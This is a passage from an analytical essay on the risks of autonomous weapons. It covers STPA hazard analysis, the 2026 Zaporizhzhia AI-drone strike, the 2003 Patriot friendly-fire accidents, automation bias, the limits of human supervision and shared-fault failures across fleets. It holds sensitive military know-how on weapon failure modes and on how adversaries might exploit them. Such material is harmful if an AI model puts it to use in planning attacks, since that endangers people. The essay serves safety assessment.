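| Wrongly given | The software orders a launch while the aircraft on the radar is friendly | The interceptor kills the crew |
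| Mistimed | The software orders a launch only once the hostile drone is over housing | Wreckage falls on residents |
| Stopped too soon | Firing ends after one interceptor has missed | The drone hits the base |
| Applied too long | Firing continues after the drone has crashed | An interceptor homes in on another aircraft |

Writing "while the software wrongly labels the aircraft hostile" in the second row would be a mistake, because it names only one of the possible causes. The software could label the aircraft correctly, for instance, and the interceptor could still go to a friendly jet that is chasing the drone.

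One example shows what the fourth step adds. The software orders a launch at a friendly aircraft because its list labels the aircraft "hostile", and it has that label because no IFF reply arrived. The set may have been dead, a hill may have blocked the signal, or someone may have loaded the wrong codes that morning. In each case the rule treats the missing reply as evidence of hostility. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that fall back on a default value when information fails to arrive. The fault therefore lies more in the rule than in the IFF set, and better sets would only make the error rarer.

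The second row of the table implies that the software must not order a launch while the aircraft is friendly. Engineers can't build that requirement directly, because the software has no way to check its label against the truth, but they can build substitutes. The software could treat a missing reply as "unknown", wait for a second sensor to agree, or hold fire in a corridor reserved for returning aircraft. Each of these makes the failure in the first row more likely, because a hostile drone might also be silent or fly down the corridor. The table at least shows the base's commanders both dangers, but they have to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

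The halt command should be analyzed in the same way. The supervisor may never give it, may give it too late after being slow to notice the fault, or may give it during a real attack.

### Why the stored picture goes wrong

Analysts can write that a learned classifier labelled a friendly aircraft hostile, but they often cannot say why, because the classifier is a "black box". Leveson and Thomas treat such a scenario as unfinished because nobody can prevent bad information without knowing the reason for it. For learned software, the nearest substitute for that reason is a list of the conditions in which the label is likely to be wrong.

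Distribution shift heads that list. A change in conditions can ruin a good test result even when the software has met every one of the conditions before. Suppose the air base's developers tested their classifier on friendly aircraft, 95 per cent of which approached in clear weather and 5 per cent in heavy rain. The classifier mislabelled 5 in every 1,000 aircraft in clear weather and 100 in every 1,000 in rain. The overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each condition was:

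In testing: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 10 errors per 1,000 aircraft

Now suppose that war comes in the wet season and 60 per cent of flights return through rain:

In use: 0.40 × 5 + 0.60 × 100 = 62 errors per 1,000 aircraft

The unchanged software makes six times as many errors. The developers could have predicted this because they had recorded the results for rain separately. They would have no such figure for smoke or snow if neither appeared in the tests, and if the manufacturer quotes only the overall rate, the buyer cannot predict even the increase in rain.

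New weapons make the problem worse because nobody has field data from them. A low-flying attack drone films its targets from heights and angles that earlier aircraft seldom used. A fast interceptor has only a few shaky images to work from. Developers can borrow images from older weapons, but those images differ in these ways. They can also generate images with a simulator, but it reproduces only the effects that its programmers thought to include. Because field data comes from using the weapon, the army has to decide whether to use it without the data it wants for that decision.

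The weapon can also change the conditions in which it operates. Friendly pilots who hear that a new defence fires without human approval may return by different routes and at different heights, and the classifier will then have to identify approaches that were rare when its developers collected the training data. An enemy who redesigns drones every few weeks also makes that data less representative. Past data becomes outdated fastest in conflicts where both sides are adapting, and those are also the conflicts in which armies are most eager to field new systems.

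Sensors are a separate source of error, even when they work properly. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its engines on touching the ground, and its software relied on sensors in the landing legs to detect that moment. The legs gave off false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. On a weapon, a missing sensor may be a more serious problem. A heat-seeking camera can detect a truck's engine but not who is sitting in the back, and more training data cannot make up for the missing measurement.

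A strike on a correctly labelled target can still harm what surrounds it. When an interceptor destroys a hostile drone over a village, people may die even though the classifier made no mistake. Testers normally wouldn't count this as an error, because they score labels rather than consequences. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a related gap: developers train a model on what a category of target looks like but never show it the object that the operators have in mind. The operators choose "fuel tank", and the weapon attacks some fuel tank, along with whatever happens to be next to it. Analysts can catch this in the third step if they include the surroundings in each entry. STPA's drawings represent commands and information but do not normally show how close things are to each other, so they should be accompanied by a map.

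A lost link can break the loop in either direction. If the supervisor's halt command does not reach a launcher, the launcher keeps firing even though the supervisor acted correctly. If the launcher's reports do not reach the supervisor, the screen may keep displaying the last one it received, making it look as if nothing new is happening. Engineers have to decide in advance what a launcher does when it receives no signal. Holding fire protects friendly aircraft but leaves the base open to a real attack, and continuing to fire does the reverse. One sensible compromise is to base the launcher's response on the last confirmed order and how long ago it arrived. Drones that fly beyond radio range pose a further problem. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts a drone off, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards. If so, developers also learn the least from these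 missions, which have the least supervision.

To allow for an enemy, Leveson and Thomas also ask at each point in the loop whether an adversary could have caused the problem. An opponent might falsify what a sensor measures, block a report, tamper with the rules or interfere with an order on its way. Asking this takes little extra work because the analysts have already listed the places where wrong information would do harm. Rain is no more likely to fall because the classifier handles it badly, but an opponent who discovers a weakness will try to trigger it as often as possible. An error that occurred once in 10,000 trials could then become common within a week, so assessors should not dismiss an entry just because its natural cause is rare.

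### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The early official accounts gave no sign that the drone was unusual. The Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) that the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. By evening the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

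Seven weeks later the *New York Times* published an investigation, which other outlets summarised. The death toll had risen to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports how the Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage explained the strike. Operators had sent the drone towards that station, and near the end of the flight its software was to choose a target by itself. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building close to the station and exploded nearby without reaching a tank, killing the three.

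The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that led the investigators to believe no one was steering it. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that the module's contents were not encrypted. The module held images of terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

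The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody could intervene during the flight. They do not establish that software picked the target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates in silence. The computer is inconclusive too, since a module of this kind could serve for navigation alone. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own and said that resellers offer them widely. The case for autonomous selection therefore rests mainly on the code, for which the public relies on the word of Ukrainian officials. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

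The officials' account is still the most likely. Wreckage found before 6 July had the same combination of camera, computer and missing antenna, and Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Until now, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to track targets that an operator had already chosen.

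Whether the strike was an accident depends on what the operators intended. They aimed at a petrol station in a city. If they meant to burn it with its customers inside, the deaths were no accident, even though the drone missed its tank, and the case belongs under misuse. The wreckage can't show what they intended, so the analysis below assumes that the army would have wanted to spare the three people.

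For such an army, the first step alone would have raised a serious objection. Civilian deaths are a loss, and an explosion within reach of civilians is a hazard whether or not the drone hits its target. If the drone had found its way round the building, it would have attacked propane tanks at a petrol station during the day, which might have killed more people. If the analysis had listed only "misses the target" as a hazard, engineers would have improved the steering and left the greater danger in place. STPA does not prevent this omission, because the stakeholders choose the losses and may not count harm to the people at the petrol station.

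Even without hindsight, the drawing would have shown the next problem. After launch, no line ran from an operator to the drone or back. No person could call off the attack, so only the software could, and it would have needed information about people nearby. The module reportedly contained terrain images and categories of target, neither of which would have indicated that the station was full.

Analysts who go through the commands can identify errors that could lead the drone to hit the building. A turn can be missing or late, or the order to attack can be wrong because something blocks the way. The same errors would appear in an analysis of any aircraft that flies low through a city. The stored images might have been old or too coarse to show the building, the camera might have detected it too late, the drone might have been unable to turn tightly enough, or the planned route might have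 passed too close. No published finding establishes the cause.

None of those causes involves recognising propane tanks. A developer could have doubled the number of tank photographs in the training data and raised the classifier's score without changing how these three people died. Separate tests of the aircraft and the classifier could also have missed the danger, which came from using the classifier to steer the aircraft between buildings. The aircraft may have flown properly with a pilot, and the classifier may have worked properly on images.

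It is also unclear how much the operators could learn from the result. The drone had no antenna, so it could not send back images, and Ukraine recovered some of the other drones in the attack largely intact after they failed to explode. Unless the Russians observed the attack from another aircraft, Ukrainian investigators may now know more than they do about how the drone failed.

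## Checking whether a person can intervene in time

The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so nobody could have called it off. Many combined systems have a supervisor, but that person is a safeguard only if they can notice a fault, understand it and stop the weapon before it has done most of its harm. An assessor can check the timing with simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish whether the supervisor would use the time well. Much of the evidence on this comes from cases in which people accepted a machine's judgement that they could have rejected.

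### The parts of damage potential

Scharre starts with a weapon's inherent hazard, the harm a single wrong action can do. This depends on the warhead, the kind of target and the surroundings. At the fictional air base, it also depends on which aircraft are flying. A wrong launch at a fighter endangers one or two people, while one at a transport aircraft might endanger a hundred. The base's damage potential therefore rises when an evacuation begins, even though the launchers are unchanged.

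The next step is to compare the rate of engagement with the delay before correction. If one faulty launcher at the base fires every 5 seconds and a supervisor takes 30 seconds to stop it, it wrongly launches 30 ÷ 5 = 6 interceptors. It has only 12 interceptors and fires the last one 55 seconds after the first, so a supervisor who needs a minute prevents nothing. Cutting the delay from 30 seconds to 20 would prevent two launches, but cutting it from 90 to 60 would prevent none, even though it would look like progress in a training report.

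The interceptor's range determines how many aircraft the launcher can threaten. Doubling the range quadruples the area covered. The extra range matters most when few aircraft are flying, because a launcher with plenty of aircraft nearby will use up its interceptors anyway.

If the target is far enough away, the supervisor may also have time to stop a missile after launch. Operators of the American Patriot system can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. Suppose the base's interceptors had the same feature and took 18 seconds to reach an aircraft. When the supervisor stepped in at 30 seconds, three of the six interceptors would still be in flight, so the supervisor could save three aircraft, but only if the halt control also aborts interceptors that have already launched.

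The supervisor's 30 seconds is an assumption in all these figures. Scharre warns that a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control" if the car is driving itself through dense traffic at highway speed.

### Drawing up a time budget

A time budget shows how much of the warning time is left for a person. The assessor divides the distance at which the base detects an object by the object's speed, then subtracts the time that the software needs to classify it and the time that an interceptor needs to reach it:

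Time for judgement = distance ÷ speed − classification − interception

The table applies this to three attackers. The classification and interception times are assumptions about the fictional base.

| | Attack drone | Cruise missile | Fast missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 m/s | 250 m/s | 1,700 m/s |
| Distance at detection | 5 km | 20 km | 100 km |
| Warning time | 100 s | 80 s | 59 s |
| Classification | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
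| Interception | 20 s | 30 s | 35 s |
| Left for a person | 70 s | 40 s | 14 s |

The assessor then asks what the person could find out in the remaining time. In 70 seconds, a supervisor might look at the object through a camera and ring the squadron to ask whether anyone is late back. In 40 seconds, they might repeat the IFF query and check a second radar. In 14 seconds, they can only read the software's label and press a button, which adds delay without any judgement of their own.

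The drone leaves the supervisor the most time, even though the base detects it at the shortest distance. But if a hill hid the drone until it was 2.5 kilometres away, the warning time would fall to 50 seconds and the supervisor would have 20. If five drones arrived together, one supervisor would have an average of 14 seconds for each, the same as for the fast missile. An assessor should therefore calculate the time budget for the worst plausible raid.

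The time budget also assumes that the supervisor is alert when a problem begins. In an email that Hawley quotes, General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Noticing a problem may be much quicker than understanding it. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took 11 seconds to identify that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misread what the aircraft was doing until it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. An assessor who measures only how fast supervisors react to an alarm will miss the time they need to understand the problem.

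### The British Tornado

Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because crews did not have time to manage every step of an engagement against a ballistic missile.

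The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, puts the accident at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, whereas Scharre dates it to the 24th. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with a faulty IFF set. A power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit most likely caused the fault.

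As the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to shoot. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired.

The inquiry found that the wrong label had been too easy to trigger. The programmed criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, including types Iraq was not known to have. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of air traffic.

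The most important finding for a time budget is that the Tornado's path was changing, so the computer would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The software's mistaken label created a deadline that did not otherwise exist, because anyone who believed the label would have thought that waiting could be fatal.

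Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, found no negligence and concluded that the battery crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). That is fair to the crew, but it should worry an assessor, because two men died even though the crew broke no rules.

### The American F/A-18

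After the Tornado accident, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

In Hawley's account of the second accident, on 2 April, a false report of a ballistic missile led an officer at battalion headquarters to order, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but a battery in automatic mode fired, and the interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18.

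Central Command's public summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. Adding another human check did not save the pilot under either account. If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first accident helped to cause the second, whereas Central Command's version means that three groups of people checked one another's work and confirmed the same error.

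The Army's board wanted to reprimand the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The day after the Tornado accident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that had locked on to his aircraft, destroying the battery's radar but killing nobody. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The crews did not fire again during the campaign. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force would often have had too little time to give permission to fire at them.

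### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The board identified three shortcomings behind the accidents. The encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

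According to the board, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the campaign and the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two wrong engagements would be an error rate of one in a million. But American crews fired only 11 times, and they hit their own side in two of those, or 18 per cent. Both rates are correct, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a label.

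There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software had mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles and nine real ones over the campaign. A crew who trusted every missile report would have been wrong about half the time, yet the manufacturer could truthfully claim that the software correctly identified 99.975 per cent of friendly flights.

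The board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the IFF equipment and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing from July 2003 had gone further and advised crews to operate the system manually. The briefing also warned against "autonomous fire units". "Autonomous" probably means cut off from headquarters, as it does in the British summary, rather than free to fire without approval.

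### Training people to supervise a machine

In 2004, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the accidents had become almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the investigators' files, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the causes to decisions that others had made years before. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crews, without properly working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills until they were good at them and took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

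*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in the supervisor's job. Engineers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then leave a person in place to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation can increase the need for training, because the supervisor has to know when the machine is wrong but gets less practice at the task than someone who did it by hand.

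Hawley and colleagues want crews to master routine operations first, with clear standards and feedback after each exercise, and then learn to handle situations that the drills do not cover, including false labels. The Defense Science Board likewise asked for confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed the crew about. Hawley and colleagues call the aim positive human control, in which a person decides whether to fire by thinking the problem through rather than by following the machine's recommendation.

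Armies rarely give operators enough time for this kind of training. By 2017, the Army was teaching Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its labels. But the Army had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

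Hawley studied one weapon and had no comparison group, so he could not show that better-trained operators would have avoided shooting down the Tornado. However, he had warned the Army about relying on automatic control in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Because he wrote the warning before the events, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Hawley claims only to predict what kinds of error people will make, not when or how often.

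Whether a person can intervene in time also depends on the organisation that runs the weapon. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. An assessor therefore can't assume that a weapon with a good record in one service will do as well in another.

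### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can provide the comparison group that accident investigations lack. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to important events, and others did not. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Some of those with the computer also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

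In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to a supervisor's. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember the label for one of them and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. Before they made their final choice, a robot gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their first choice, participants changed their minds 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

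The participants did not know that the advice was random. They were unsure of their own memories, so it was reasonable to give weight to a second opinion. Their mistake was to rely on an adviser without knowing how often it had been right. A Patriot crew with only a symbol on a screen, no wider picture and no warning about misclassification was in a similar position. Crews need to know the software's error rate, preferably for the conditions they are in.

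Familiarity with AI also affects how much people trust it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. An introductory course could therefore leave supervisors more trusting of AI than they were before it.

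These experiments show that people over-rely on automated advice even without the pressures of combat or the Army's training to trust the system. None of them tested a trained crew that feared for its life, so their percentages cannot be used to predict how often a real supervisor would fail.

### Whether supervision is worth having

Scharre argues that people can stop a fault from repeating itself, but he does not claim that a human supervisor will prevent the first error. People were involved in both Patriot accidents, and the aircraft were still shot down. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and he thinks a version that nobody could halt might have destroyed many more in Iraq.

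In the CNAS report, Danzig sees little and declining benefit in keeping people in the loop. Hawley's findings support much of this. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice. Scharre also accepts part of the argument, noting that in very fast chess a human partner adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors. He expects the computer's advantage to spread to slower games as computers improve.

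The events of 2003 support both men, but over different periods. Human judgement added little in the minute before each launch. Over the following days, commanders changed the procedures and then took away the crews' authority to fire, which ended the accidents. Scharre's fail-safe worked, but it took days. That would be too slow for the fictional air base, where a launcher can fire all its interceptors in 55 seconds.

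More time does not always mean better judgement. Scharre describes an American crew over Serbia in 1999 who were steering a bomb towards a suspected radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The crew needed only nine seconds because they were already in control, could see the target for themselves and had one simple question to answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute but could see only a symbol selected by the software.

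Scharre is therefore likely to be right when the weapon waits for approval or fires slowly enough for someone to stop it, and when the supervisor has practised refusing and has information that does not come from the software. He also stresses physical access, because the crew of a ship or base can disconnect a faulty weapon by hand, whereas a remote supervisor depends on a radio link and on software that may share the fault. Danzig is likely to be right when the time budget leaves only a few seconds, when one person must watch many targets, or when the screen shows only the machine's conclusion. Fear and haste can lead people to make mistakes on other systems too, as when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets within about a minute, which Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes.

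Where the weapon operates is a less reliable guide. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but that close combat on the ground needs human judgement. In 2009, as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, he approved fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. His case also shows that a careful person can approve a mistake when every source agrees. Nor is the sky always as simple as he describes, since the Tornado was shot down on a published route back to its own base.

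Engineers can change some of these conditions. If the air base's launcher had to pause after its first shot until the supervisor confirmed the target, a fault would cause one wrong launch instead of six. In a real attack, however, the pause could delay a second interceptor that the base needed at once. The C-RAM system, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells, uses software to mark no-fire zones around friendly aircraft and also requires an operator to verify each target.

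### Signs that supervision has become nominal

Hawley reports that officials have claimed human control over air defences when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. To tell whether operators have real control, an assessor needs to compare how often they approve the software's recommendations with how often those recommendations are wrong. A high approval rate alone proves little, because the software may usually be right. If later reviews find that one recommendation in 100 was wrong, operators who refused only one in 1,000 caught at most a tenth of the errors.

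The assessor can also ask operators why they approved a particular engagement. If they can only repeat the system's label, they probably did not make their own decision. Other warning signs are a supervisor who has never used the halt control in a realistic exercise, and an increase in weapons or targets per supervisor without a new time budget.

The consequences crews expect from a mistake also affect whether they intervene. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that missing an enemy missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft could kill fewer than ten. A crew who weigh the two mistakes this way, or who expect their commanders to, will be reluctant to refuse a launch even when they have doubts.

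The most direct check is to plant false labels in exercises without telling the crew when. The assessor records how many the crew catch, how long they take and how often they wrongly halt a real engagement. The last figure matters because a crew could catch every planted error by refusing everything. If the crew rarely catch the errors within the time budget, the assessor should calculate the damage potential as though nobody could intervene. For one launcher at the air base, this raises the number of wrong launches from six to 12.

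## Working out how far one fault can spread

Those 12 wrong launches come from a single launcher, but the air base has 40, all running the same software. Scharre argues that an armed force should add up the damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do, because a flaw in one copy of the software is probably in all the others. Low prices raise that total by letting forces buy more weapons. Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million drones in one year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. One small drone can do far less harm than a bomber, so an assessor who examines drones one at a time may see little risk.

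Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many units fail at once. Such a fault can cause one very large accident instead of a series of small ones, even if the average number of failures stays the same.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose that each of 40 launchers has a 1 per cent chance in any month of developing a fault that makes it fire at friendly aircraft. The expected number of faulty launchers is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The expected number is the same whether each launcher fails for its own reasons, such as a damaged sensor, or all 40 fail for the same reason, because it depends only on each launcher's chance of failing.

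If the faults are independent, the chance that exactly k launchers fail is the number of ways to choose k from 40, multiplied by 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁴⁰⁻ᵏ. If the launchers share the fault completely, either all fail or none do.

| Faulty launchers in a month | Chance if faults are independent | Chance if the fault is fully shared | Wrong launches in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 0 | 6 |
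| 2 | 5.3% | 0 | 12 |
| 3 to 39 | 0.7% | 0 | 18 or more |
| 40 | Practically 0 | 1% | 240 |

The average is 2.4 wrong launches a month in both cases (0.4 × 6, or 0.01 × 240). It probably understates the danger of the second case, because 240 wrong launches would be more than 40 times as bad as six. An air force can recover from the loss of an aircraft, but 240 interceptors could destroy every friendly aircraft in range, and the base would have used up half its ammunition.

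A shared fault also makes a year without faulty launchers more likely. With independent faults, the base would have about five faulty launchers a year, and its engineers could learn from each one. With a fully shared fault, it has an 89 per cent chance of having none that year. Commanders could easily take such a year as proof that the software was safe and relax supervision.

Most real systems fall between fully independent and fully shared failures. If a tenth of each launcher's 1 per cent monthly chance of failure comes from causes shared by all 40, the expected number of failures is still 0.4 a month, but there is now a 0.1 per cent chance each month that all 40 fail together. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Almost the whole risk of a mass failure depends on it, and it is very hard to estimate for a new weapon because shared failures are rare and there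 are no long-term records. An assessor without data should try several values, since leaving the factor out amounts to setting it at zero.

The figure of 240 depends on one control halting every launcher. If the supervisor had to halt them separately, the first at 30 seconds and another every 5 seconds after that, only the first six halted would have interceptors left. The base would make 459 of a possible 480 wrong launches.

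The same arithmetic applies to a fault that prevents firing. If one launcher fails to respond to a real attack, the base loses a fortieth of its defence, but if all 40 share the fault, it has no defence, and its staff may not find out until the drones arrive.

### How weapons come to share a fault

Some shared faults are in the program code. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines. Rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave 2,000 errors. Most of them might never matter, but every aircraft running the same version has all of them.

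Software from competing companies can share faults, because the companies may have trained it on the same data. InternetUA's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to a labelled library for defence contractors. More than 100 companies have access to battlefield footage through a Ukrainian data service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If labellers marked a type of farm lorry in such footage as military, classifiers from several companies could learn the same mistake. The shared footage may still improve each classifier, since it comes from real combat and few companies could collect as much themselves.

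An update can put a new fault into every weapon within hours, and it can also change what the weapon can do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the process military institutions use to write rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it was not designed for equipment that gains major new abilities from an update a week later.

Weapons with different software can also share parts. The Zaporizhzhia drones, for example, contained a widely sold computer module. A design error in such a module could affect many kinds of drone, conceivably on both sides of a war.

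Weapons that have no parts in common can still fail together if they depend on the same radio signals. Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled in Ukraine when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The company says electronic warfare left many drones there with effective hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent early in the conflict, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Giving two drone models different classifiers will not keep them on course if they lose a navigation signal they both rely on.

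An intruder may need to break into only one system. Scharre describes two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Their method worked on a type of car, not just one vehicle. Armies create a similar exposure when they connect many units to one command network. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025) reports that a US Army memo called one such network "very high risk". Anduril replied that early security reviews had found vulnerabilities in a test environment and that engineers had corrected them within weeks. The 1 per cent in the table can't represent an intruder, who can wait for the moment when a mass failure would do the most harm.

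### When the units react to one another

In a swarm, a fault can arise even when every unit works as designed. Scharre compares swarms to ants, termites and bees, whose simple individual actions produce complex group behaviour.

Suppose engineers link the launchers at the air base so that each can use what the others detect. A launcher then treats an aircraft as hostile if its own software labels it hostile or if at least two other launchers have done so. The rule is reasonable because a hill may block one launcher's radar. Suppose also that each launcher, working alone, mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100, and that these errors are independent.

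Testers who try one launcher will measure an error rate of 1 per cent. If they link three, two or more will mislabel the same aircraft only about three times in 10,000, so the rule will hardly ever matter. With all 40 linked, at least two will mislabel the aircraft about 6 per cent of the time, and the others will then treat it as hostile too, even though every launcher has followed the rule correctly. The danger comes from using the rule in a large group, so testers would have to run something close to the full group to find it.

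The group could be safer than a single launcher under another rule, which would let a launcher fire only if more than half of the group identified the target as hostile. Independent errors would then almost never lead to a launch, although a hostile drone that only a few launchers could detect would get through. But launchers with identical software are unlikely to make independent errors. Whatever causes one launcher to make an error may affect all 40, in which case the vote adds no protection. The vote could even do harm, because a supervisor who sees 40 launchers agree may take this as 40 separate confirmations.

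Swarms are also harder to stop or examine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that they are decentralised and that decisions to attack arise from exchanges between sensors and vehicles. Removing one drone may therefore not change how the group behaves.

Armed forces have limited experience with drone swarms. The United States tested more than 100 very small drones together in 2016, and Israel reported a swarm strike in Gaza in 2021. In Ukraine, software from the company Swarmer lets a few drones determine which attacks first, but the company told reporters that a person must authorise any attack. Zak Kallenborn, a drone specialist at King's College London, told Straight Arrow News that swarms had until then been more a prediction than a reality.

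### The test near Bakhmut

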